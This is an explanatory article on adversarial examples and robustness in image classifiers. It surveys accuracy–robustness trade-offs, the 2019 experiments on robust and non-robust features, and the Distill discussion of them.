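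Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs. A standard model labels them, and the robust model must stay close to those labels while resisting perturbations. In the example, the unlabelled inputs show how much $x_3$ varies, so training penalises weight on it. The weights become about (1, 0.53, 0.16), and the error falls to 0.47, lower than before the perturbed copies were added. A version without unlabelled data did about as well as ordinary adversarial training when Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. Extra data can evidently recover part of the lost accuracy. A network that Yair Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 with additional unlabelled images reached 89.7% standard and 59.5% robust accuracy, both higher than those of the TRADES network listed in RobustBench.

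### The leaderboard in 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the table of Croce and colleagues has 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on about 300 million synthetic images mixed with real ones (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its standard accuracy is 9 points higher than that of the 2019 TRADES network and its robust accuracy is 21 points higher, so improving one measure has not required lowering the other.

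Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with standard models. The best standard models in that comparison are well ahead of the most robust ones:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Most robust network | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Best standard model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

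On CIFAR-10, Bunzel ranks a different network first, with 75.3% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list that network at 73.1%, possibly because they also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed similar figures, 79.7% and 62.3%, for another robust Swin-L network on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

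Part of the gap in the table comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models only with standard models of identical architecture, the average accuracy loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it was 4.0 points. These comparisons are approximate because the standard accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training procedures. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used older training recipes for the standard models, which makes the loss look smaller.

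The best CIFAR-10 systems still trade accuracy against robustness. MixedNUTS, which combines a standard classifier with a robust one, has 95.2% standard and 69.7% robust accuracy in RobustBench. Its standard accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leading network's, and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower. The leading network is only about one point less accurate than RobustBench's standard network, but the standard network is much smaller, so the comparison understates the loss of accuracy. Current methods clearly sacrifice accuracy for robustness. But both measures have improved steadily, so it is unlikely that the images require a sacrifice as large as the present one, though they may require a smaller one.

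### Scaling up, and images that change their class

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The values of $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fit showed that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data used. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, with the same computing budget, gained about one point of robust accuracy over it.

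The fitted curves also level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the leading network. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the forecast extends the curves to about a billion times more computation.

To find out what might cause such a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The three people then classified the originals and were about 25 percentage points more accurate. If they had also recognized every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

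The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges named its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. That rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimated human average to 96.5%. Three judges from the research team are too few for precise estimates, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a slight change can matter more than in a larger photograph.

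The result still shows that changes within a budget of 8/255 can alter what a picture depicts. Stutz and colleagues' objection to the toy problem, that an attacked input may truly belong to another class, therefore applies to part of a standard benchmark. The result also limits what class separation can establish. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would label the altered horse a horse, because the image is close to a real horse picture and far from the other images in the dataset. That label counts as robust and does not reduce standard accuracy, since such pictures do not occur in the test set. A perfect robust score at this budget may therefore be compatible with perfect standard accuracy, but only for a classifier that labels some attacked images differently than people do.

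## The 2019 experiments on robust and non-robust features

In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features predict the label, but a small attack reverses them. Benchmark results can't show whether photographs contain similar features, because adversarial training may lower accuracy for other reasons, such as a shortage of examples. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues, including Tsipras, tested for such features by altering the training data. They built new training sets from existing images, trained networks on them in the ordinary way, and measured the networks' accuracy on unmodified test images.

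### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with labels $y$ = +1 and $y$ = −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, for example one that measures how furry the animal in a picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

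$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature's sign matches the label, so its average measures how strongly the two correlate. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label after an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

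Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows for input $x$, and the infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but does not satisfy the second condition for any γ of zero or more, so the attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

The worked example from the toy problem has a strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features with means of 0.03$y$. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the correlations are:

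| Feature | Without attack | After the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The strong feature's correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attacker can lower it by only 0.06, so the feature is 0.84-robustly useful. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of about 0.032 over the whole dataset. Dividing by that figure gives the average a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, but magnifies the attacker's shift from 0.06 to 1.90. The average is therefore both the most useful feature in the table and the easiest to reverse. Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on the attacker's budget. At ε = 0.02, the average still has a correlation of 0.32 after the attack, which makes it a robust feature.

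To connect these definitions with networks, Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f \cdot f(x)\right).$$

In a deep network, the features in $F$ are the activations in the penultimate layer, which the last layer weights and adds. Ordinary training lowers the loss by making this sum correlate with the label, whether or not the correlation would survive an attack. Adversarial training penalizes features whose correlation with the label would not survive one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions also classify as non-robust some contrived features that nobody would intuitively describe that way, so their case depends mainly on the experiments.

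### A training set filtered through a robust model

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Nobody can list the non-robust features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values.

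They then replaced every training image. Suppose the image $x$ shows a frog. They computed its representation $g(x)$ in the robust model and picked another training image at random, perhaps a ship. Starting from the ship, they adjusted the pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \left\| g(x_r) - g(x) \right\|_2.$$

The resulting image $x_r$ has nearly the same representation as the frog, and it received the label "frog".

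The random starting image determines what else $x_r$ contains. The robust model's representation should contain little information about the frog's non-robust features, so matching that representation should not copy them into $x_r$. Any non-robust features in $x_r$ come from the starting image, the ship. Because that image was chosen without regard to the frog's label, these features do not predict the labels across the set as a whole. This reasoning assumes that matching the representation leaves all other features unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption but could not check it, since they had no access to features outside the model.

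Finally, they trained a new network on the "robustified" images with ordinary training and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. They also built a control set the same way, but with representations from a standard model.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
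| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images was trained without adversarial examples, yet it classified nearly half of the test images correctly under the smaller attack. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and trying a second attack lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points, so a weak attack does not explain the result. Starting the descent from random noise instead of a photograph worked about as well, with 84.1% standard accuracy and 29.4% robust accuracy under the larger attack.

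The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network trained on robustified images, using a budget of 0.25. Its robust accuracy was 77.3% on the robustified training images, 62.5% on robustified versions of the test images, and 48.3% on the ordinary test images. Some robustness is therefore lost on new images, and more is lost because ordinary photographs differ from robustified ones. The method also evidently produces robustness only against small perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested it with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training but only 2.0% after ordinary training on robustified images. They attribute the gap to non-robust features remaining in those images.

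The control shows that the robustness comes from the robust model's features, not from the procedure. Unlike the robust set's images, the control images tend to resemble the image they started from, so a picture of a ship may carry the label "frog". Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they trained networks with other architectures on the two sets, so the new images do not merely encode the weights of the model used to make them.

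Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude from this first experiment, in *Discussion and Author Responses*, that no ingredient of ordinary training, such as gradient descent or a particular network design, is enough to make a network vulnerable on every dataset, because the same ingredients produced a fairly robust network here. The experiment is weaker evidence about which property of ordinary photographs causes the problem, because robustified images differ from photographs in many ways and carry information from a model that was already robust. Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one.

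The result from the control set is harder to dismiss. A network reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on images whose visible content mostly did not match their labels. But the gradient descent that produced those images could change the pixels by any amount, whereas the second experiment strictly limits the change.

### A dog with the label "cat"

The second experiment starts with a photograph of a dog from the training set. A standard network classifies it correctly. PGD then takes 100 small steps that raise the network's probability for "cat", while keeping the total change within an ℓ2 length of 0.5. A person still sees the same dog, but the network now answers "cat". Ilyas and colleagues take the network's side and add the picture to a new training set with the label "cat". They do the same with every other training image, choosing a target class $t$ and solving

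$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L_C(x', t),$$

where $L_C$ is the loss of the standard network. They then train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because the images labelled "cat" don't look like cats. If a network trained on it can recognize ordinary photographs of cats, it must have learned to do so from the perturbations toward "cat", which must therefore contain something that those photographs also contain.

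Engstrom and colleagues contrast this with what would happen if adversarial examples were mere defects. Suppose the first network gives a large weight to a feature unrelated to the label in natural images. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the feature up or down. A new network trained on the attacked images would also learn to rely on that feature, since it predicts the labels in those images. But the feature would be uninformative in natural images, so the new network would do no better than chance on them.

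### Random and permuted labels

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, they drew each target at random from all the classes. In the other, every class had a fixed target, the next class in the list. With CIFAR-10's class order, this means images of dogs are all labeled "frog" and images of birds are all labeled "cat".

Even when targets are chosen at random, a robust feature can end up weakly correlated with the labels. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which is robust because an attacker can change it by only 0.1. Assigning the labels at random makes the feature uncorrelated with them, but the attack then pushes it slightly toward the target. Among the images labelled "cat", the real cats now have a value of 1.1 and the dogs −0.9, so the average is 0.1. Among those labelled "dog", the average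 is −0.1. The visible difference between cats and dogs is therefore weakly correlated with the labels, in the same direction as in the original photographs. A network that learns this correlation could classify new photographs correctly without using any non-robust feature.

Permuted labels make the test stricter because they make robust features misleading. With only these two classes, every image labelled "cat" would show a dog and have a feature value of −0.9, while every image labelled "dog" would show a cat and have a value of 0.9. A network that relied on this feature would call every real cat a dog. Since robust features lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, a network that does well must have learned from non-robust features and given them more weight than the visible content.

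The worked example from the toy problem shows that a classifier can pass this test. If we subtract 0.06$y$ from every weak feature, leave the strong feature unchanged, and reverse all the labels, the weak features agree with the new labels, while the strong feature disagrees with them 95% of the time. The best classifier for this data therefore counts the strong feature as evidence for the opposite class, but the weak features nearly always outweigh it. That classifier is still right about 99.4% of the time on the original inputs and labels.

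### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, where they used an ℓ2 budget of 3 because the images are larger. The networks had the following accuracies on unmodified test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
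| Perturbed, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so both networks learned a great deal from the perturbations. The 43.7% is more remarkable because that network could have fitted its training labels by recognizing the objects and learning a wrong name for each class. To check how far it had done this, Ilyas and colleagues scored its answers on the test images against the permuted labels. Only 16.2% matched, compared with 43.7% for the true labels.

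The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because the dataset's nine broad classes are unbalanced. They combine 203 ImageNet classes, of which 118 are dogs. If each of the 203 contributes equally to the test set, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores about 58%. Neither relabelled training set favours this answer, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and, under the permutation, at most a tenth of the images are labelled "dog". Even so, the 64.4% is less impressive than it would be if the classes were balanced.

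Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks could learn something useful from almost any relabelled dataset, regardless of the perturbations, by repeating the procedure on CIFAR-10 with perturbations made for a robust model. These perturbations are just as small, but they seldom change the robust model's prediction, so they should add few non-robust features of the target class. With random labels, the network trained on them reached 25.2% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for perturbations from a standard model. With permuted labels, it reached 5.8%, compared with 43.7%. In the permuted case, its predictions matched the permuted labels on 65.5% of test images, so it had mostly learned to recognize the objects and assign them the permuted labels.

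The two control scores also show how the versions differ. The 25.2% score is well above the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the attack created a slight correlation between robust features and the random labels. In the permuted version, such a correlation cannot raise accuracy, which falls below 10%.

To address the possibility that they had tuned their training settings until the test scores looked good, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected to imitate CIFAR-10. The networks scored 55% after training with random labels and 44% with permuted labels. Both scores are higher than expected from the usual relationship between scores on the two test sets. For the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues also reported each network's accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best, because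 identifying the best point would have required correctly labelled images.

Crawford and colleagues later reproduced both versions on CIFAR-10, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) obtained similar results with the random-label version on five collections of medical images. There too, the relabelled images look unchanged but mislabelled, even to a trained radiologist.

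These experiments show that the perturbations contain information about classes that generalizes to new photographs. This counts against explaining adversarial examples purely by overfitting, because quirks that a network learned from its training sample would not help a second network classify unseen images. The experiments do not show how much an ordinary network depends on non-robust features. An attack may make those features much stronger than they are in natural images, and therefore easier to learn from the relabelled sets than from photographs. The 43.7% therefore cannot be read as the share of a standard network's 95.3% accuracy that comes from non-robust features.

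### Why adversarial examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on a different half of the data. The relabelling results suggest why: if non-robust features are properties of the data, two networks trained on separate samples will probably learn many of the same ones. An attacker who adds the non-robust features of a cat to a dog picture to fool one network will then also fool the other. This would also help explain why different models often make the same mistake on an adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues had observed.

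Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five network designs: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained one network of each design on the permuted CIFAR-10 set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. Each network's accuracy on unmodified photographs indicates how readily its design learns the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. They also trained a network of each design on the original images and counted how often it was fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

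Designs that learned more from the perturbed images were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks. The same relationship held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended class. One would expect this if the networks shared features, but five data points are modest evidence. Similar designs may also share other traits that affect both measurements.

Later comparisons with robust models complicate this explanation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transferred weakly between standard classifiers and more strongly between robust ones, including those of different designs, and that even plain PGD did about as well as an attack designed for transfer. If shared non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between robust models, which rely less on those features. *Defense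 That Attacks* (2025) also reports that adversarial examples made for robust models transfer better, and attributes this to the visible, object-related features that such models share.

These findings fit a broader version of the explanation, in which attacks transfer whenever two models use the same features, robust or not. A feature that withstands most perturbations within a budget can still be altered on some images, and a perturbation that alters it will probably work on every model that relies on it. Standard networks may share fewer features because there are many more predictive patterns for each to learn. *Defense That Attacks* also found strong transfer between standard networks of closely related designs, such as two sizes of DenseNet, which is consistent with the results of Ilyas and colleagues.

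### Other sources of adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial examples may also have causes other than non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues add that theoretical work had already shown that too few training examples or high dimensionality can make a classifier vulnerable. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect only the peculiarities of one classifier. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and training on them does not teach a new network to classify ordinary photographs. Removing such peculiarities would still leave a classifier vulnerable through predictive but non-robust features.

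The dataset is not the sole cause of adversarial vulnerability either. Engstrom and colleagues note that not every model learns every predictive pattern in the data, and some architectures may be unable to use certain non-robust features. The experiments also do not show how a network stores the features that an attack exploits. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features interfere with one another. On their account, a perturbation activates many useful features that overlap with those of the target class, and a new network can learn from that mixture. Their explanation and that of Ilyas and colleagues both imply that perturbations carry information about real photographs, so the relabelling experiments alone do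 not show which is correct.

The experiments also do not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Robustness does reduce accuracy in a Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analyze in the same paper. But they also describe a two-dimensional problem in which one coordinate is predictive but easy to reverse, and the other is enough to classify every input correctly, even under attack. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses both coordinates and is accurate but vulnerable. Adversarial training produces one that ignores the easily reversed coordinate and is perfectly accurate, even under attack.

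Ignoring non-robust features also leaves less usable information in each training photograph. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had found in their own model that robust training needs more examples, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this loss of information is the reason.

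## The 2019 Distill discussion

Ilyas and colleagues released their paper in May 2019, and researchers soon debated it on social media and in reading groups. Distill, an online machine learning journal, invited several of them to comment formally. In August it published six comments with the authors' replies.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) describes its format as an experiment. Unlike peer reviewers, who usually read a paper and judge it, some commenters spent weeks repeating the experiments and designing new ones, and some changed their views as the results came in. The original authors could respond before publication and also ran new experiments.

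Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first. Each wrote his own version of the relabelling experiment, in which a network trains on slightly perturbed images with apparently wrong labels, and reproduced the main result. Nakkiran also trained networks on the published robustified images, and these networks seemed fairly robust. The checks were useful because even careful researchers can use a weak attack by accident. None of the attempted replications failed, and the remaining disagreement was about what the results meant.

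### Robust features in the relabelled images

When the new labels are random, the attack can weakly correlate them with robust features, so a network could learn from ordinary visible cues. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated how much accuracy this could produce.

Goh needed features that were certain to be robust, so he took them from a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. It has ten features, one per class, and each is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of ε can change a sum by at most ε times the length of that sum's weight vector, so Goh could prove robustness without running attacks. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, giving it only these ten numbers per image, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

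The classifier scored 23.5% after training with random labels and 6.81% with permuted labels. Guessing would score 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report that figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the random-label network beat guessing by about 53 points. Robust features could account for at least 13.5 of those points, and nonlinear features might account for more. However, Goh certified the features only against perturbations of length 0.25, half the budget used to make the relabelled images, so some may not be robust at the full budget.

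When the labels were permuted, the robust features pushed accuracy below chance. Goh found no sign that these features had helped, and concluded that non-robust features plausibly produce most of the accuracy in that version.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the permuted version partly to rule out such leakage, so their main claim does not depend on the random version. Their own control experiment, with perturbations made for a robust model, had given scores close to Goh's.

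### What counts as a useful non-robust feature

Goh's second comment asks what these features might look like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers linear features of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma},$$

where $a$ is a list of weights and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data, which gives the feature a variance of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε does the most damage by moving the input along $a$, in the direction that opposes the label. The feature's correlation with the label under attack is therefore

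$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term on the right measures how useful the feature is, and the second measures how fragile it is. A feature is fragile if natural images vary little along its direction, because rescaling this small variation to 1 also magnifies the attacker's change.

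Goh plotted the usefulness and robustness of features for the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Features with fine pixel patterns were less useful and less robust than the others. No single direction was both useful and clearly non-robust, so Goh combined directions to build features that were.

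One construction sums all the fragile features, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but the sum is predictive and easy to reverse, like the average of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem. The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile one unrelated to the label. This mixture also meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, which Goh considers a flaw in the definition.

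To see how this contamination works, suppose the first number in each input equals the label and the second is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature $x_1 + 100x_2$, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.71 with the label. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower that to about −6.4, almost entirely by changing the noise. The feature is therefore formally useful and non-robust, even though all its information about the label comes from the first number, which is robust.

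Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features but argue that the permuted experiment rules them out as an explanation. In the example, the attack would hardly affect $x_1$, which would still indicate the original class although the label was a different class. A network trained on these inputs could learn from $x_1$, which would mislead it on ordinary inputs, or from $x_2$, which is uninformative. It would fail either way, but the actual networks reached 43.7% on ordinary photographs. Goh had also noticed, with some surprise, that the experiments distinguish the two constructions although the definition does not. Ilyas and colleagues added a remark on this to the revised paper.

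Nakkiran objects more fundamentally that the definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second that has the same value on every natural image but the opposite value on images just outside the natural distribution. The second feature is equally useful, but an attacker can reverse it by moving an image slightly off the distribution. Any dataset with a robust feature therefore also has a non-robust one, whether or not its images contain hidden patterns. To make the concept informative, one has to say which functions networks actually learn, and the experiments address this better than the definition does.

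### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that seem to exploit only the peculiarities of one network. PGD follows the gradient toward a target class, so if photographs of planes usually have blue backgrounds, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane will probably make the picture slightly bluer. That change reflects a real property of plane photographs, and a second network could learn from it. Other parts of the same perturbation may affect only the network under attack.

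To isolate the second kind of change, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. The attack then minimizes

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class, $y$ the original class and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ the other networks. The first term moves $f$ toward "plane", and the second keeps the others at "dog". Adding blue would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack favours changes that affect only $f$.

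Nakkiran tested whether these examples fooled a newly trained network outside the ten. He also repeated the permuted-label experiment with them. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave an ordinary test image its true label, and how often it gave the shifted label, which is the next class in the list.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | True label after training | Shifted label after training |
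|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools the network it targets almost as often as PGD does, but the resulting examples rarely transfer to other networks. A network trained on the images it produces learns to recognize the visible objects but gives them the wrong labels. Nakkiran concludes that PGD finds features, but that adversarial examples without features are also abundant.

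The second term of the loss filters out features of the target class, but it could also strengthen non-robust features of dogs, because it keeps ten networks predicting "dog". The new network would then learn to associate these features with the wrong label as well. The experiment shows that an attack can succeed without adding shared features of the target class, though the perturbations may still contain other useful features.

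Engstrom and colleagues see the result as support for their account of transfer. The perturbations didn't transfer, and a new network learned nothing from them, which fits the trend they had found across five network designs. They also repeat that their own networks, trained on relabelled data, predicted the true labels more often than the permuted ones.

Nakkiran's own PGD results suggest that this preference depends on the set-up. With the ℓ2 attack, the network gave the true label only slightly more often than the shifted one, and with the ℓ∞ attack it gave the shifted label more often. Nakkiran used a smaller network, ten attack steps instead of 100, and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 instead of 0.5. But even the 23.7% is well above chance, so the network still learned something about the true classes from the perturbations.

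### Vulnerability from label noise and overfitting

Nakkiran's second construction removes fragile patterns from the data. Its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's and almost entirely white or almost entirely black, with pixel values near +1 or −1. Each value has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A classifier that uses overall brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value.

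Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel value then changed its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

Nakkiran suggests that the network first learns the correct rule. To also fit the wrong labels, it must assign different labels to images that look nearly identical, so its output changes steeply over short distances. The effect requires both the label noise and the pixel noise.

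With 3,072 values per image, any two training images almost certainly differ by at least 0.18 in some pixel value. A classifier could therefore, in principle, treat each mislabelled image as an isolated exception and still resist changes of 0.01 around the others. So the vulnerability depends on how an ordinary network fits the wrong labels, as well as on the labels themselves.

Engstrom and colleagues welcome the example as a demonstration that overfitting can make a network vulnerable. They argue that it also supports their point about the role of the data, because a standard network trained on such images stays robust if there is no label noise or overfitting.

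Nakkiran adds a security consequence of the original relabelling experiment. Suppose someone perturbs every training image of a dog toward "frog", and so on through the classes, but leaves the correct labels in place. The network will learn to associate frogs' non-robust features with the label "dog". This is the permuted experiment with the class names moved back by one, so the network should classify frogs as "dog" and cats as "bird" about as often as the network in that experiment was right, 43.7% of the time. An attacker could thus corrupt a network through its training data without changing any labels or visibly altering any images. Nakkiran derived this from the symmetry of the labels and did not report a separate test.

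### Learning from a network's mistakes

In the relabelling experiment, a trained network determines which perturbations go with which labels. Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that this leaks information about that network into the dataset, and that a new network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations.

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified images, with the first network's incorrect labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

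The images and labels can even come from different tasks. Wallace trained a network to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST and had it label pictures from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The network might label a dress as an "8". A second network trained only on these labelled clothes recognized 91.04% of the MNIST test digits. Adjusting the clothing images to have the same average brightness and contrast as the digits raised its accuracy to 94.5%.

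Wallace interprets all these results as distillation of the original network. He uses a further example to show that this can happen even when there is nothing in the data to learn. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to fit them all. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network misclassified it, and trained a second network on the moved points, labeled with the first network's wrong predictions. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, and its decision boundary loosely resembled the first network's.

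Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network can't just be copying the old one's parameters, because the relabelling experiment also works across different architectures. They agree that it recovers the old network's features, since that is their hypothesis. If those features were useless on new photographs, distilling them could not make the new network accurate there. The 32-point example doesn't contradict this, because Wallace scored the second network on the points that the first had memorized, not on new ones.

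They suggest that the mislabelled photographs also teach real features. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often right. They add that labels from a trained model are not always enough to reproduce it. In Nakkiran's non-transferable examples, every label matches the original network's prediction, yet the new network does not reproduce the original's behaviour.

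The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism. Wallace's results do suggest, however, that a network's success after training on mislabelled images does not by itself show that it learned imperceptible features, because it may have learned visible ones, such as green backgrounds. The permuted experiment avoids this problem because the visible content of its images is misleading.

### High-frequency patterns and other kinds of robustness

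Filtering photographs is one way to look for invisible predictive patterns without an attack. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low-frequency ones form broad areas of light and colour, and the high-frequency ones form fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs stripped of nearly everything except the highest frequencies. The networks reached about 50% accuracy using patterns so faint that the researchers had to amplify them to make them visible. With only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

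These patterns occur in ordinary photographs at their natural strength, whereas an attack may amplify the features it uses. The experiment therefore adds independent evidence that images contain predictive information people hardly notice. It doesn't show how much a network relies on that information when given the whole image.

Justin Gilmer, who worked on that study, and Dan Hendrycks cited its frequency analysis in their comment. According to Engstrom and colleagues' summary, Hendrycks and Gilmer see non-robust features as a special case of the familiar problem of models relying on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. They want robustness research to cover more than small perturbations.

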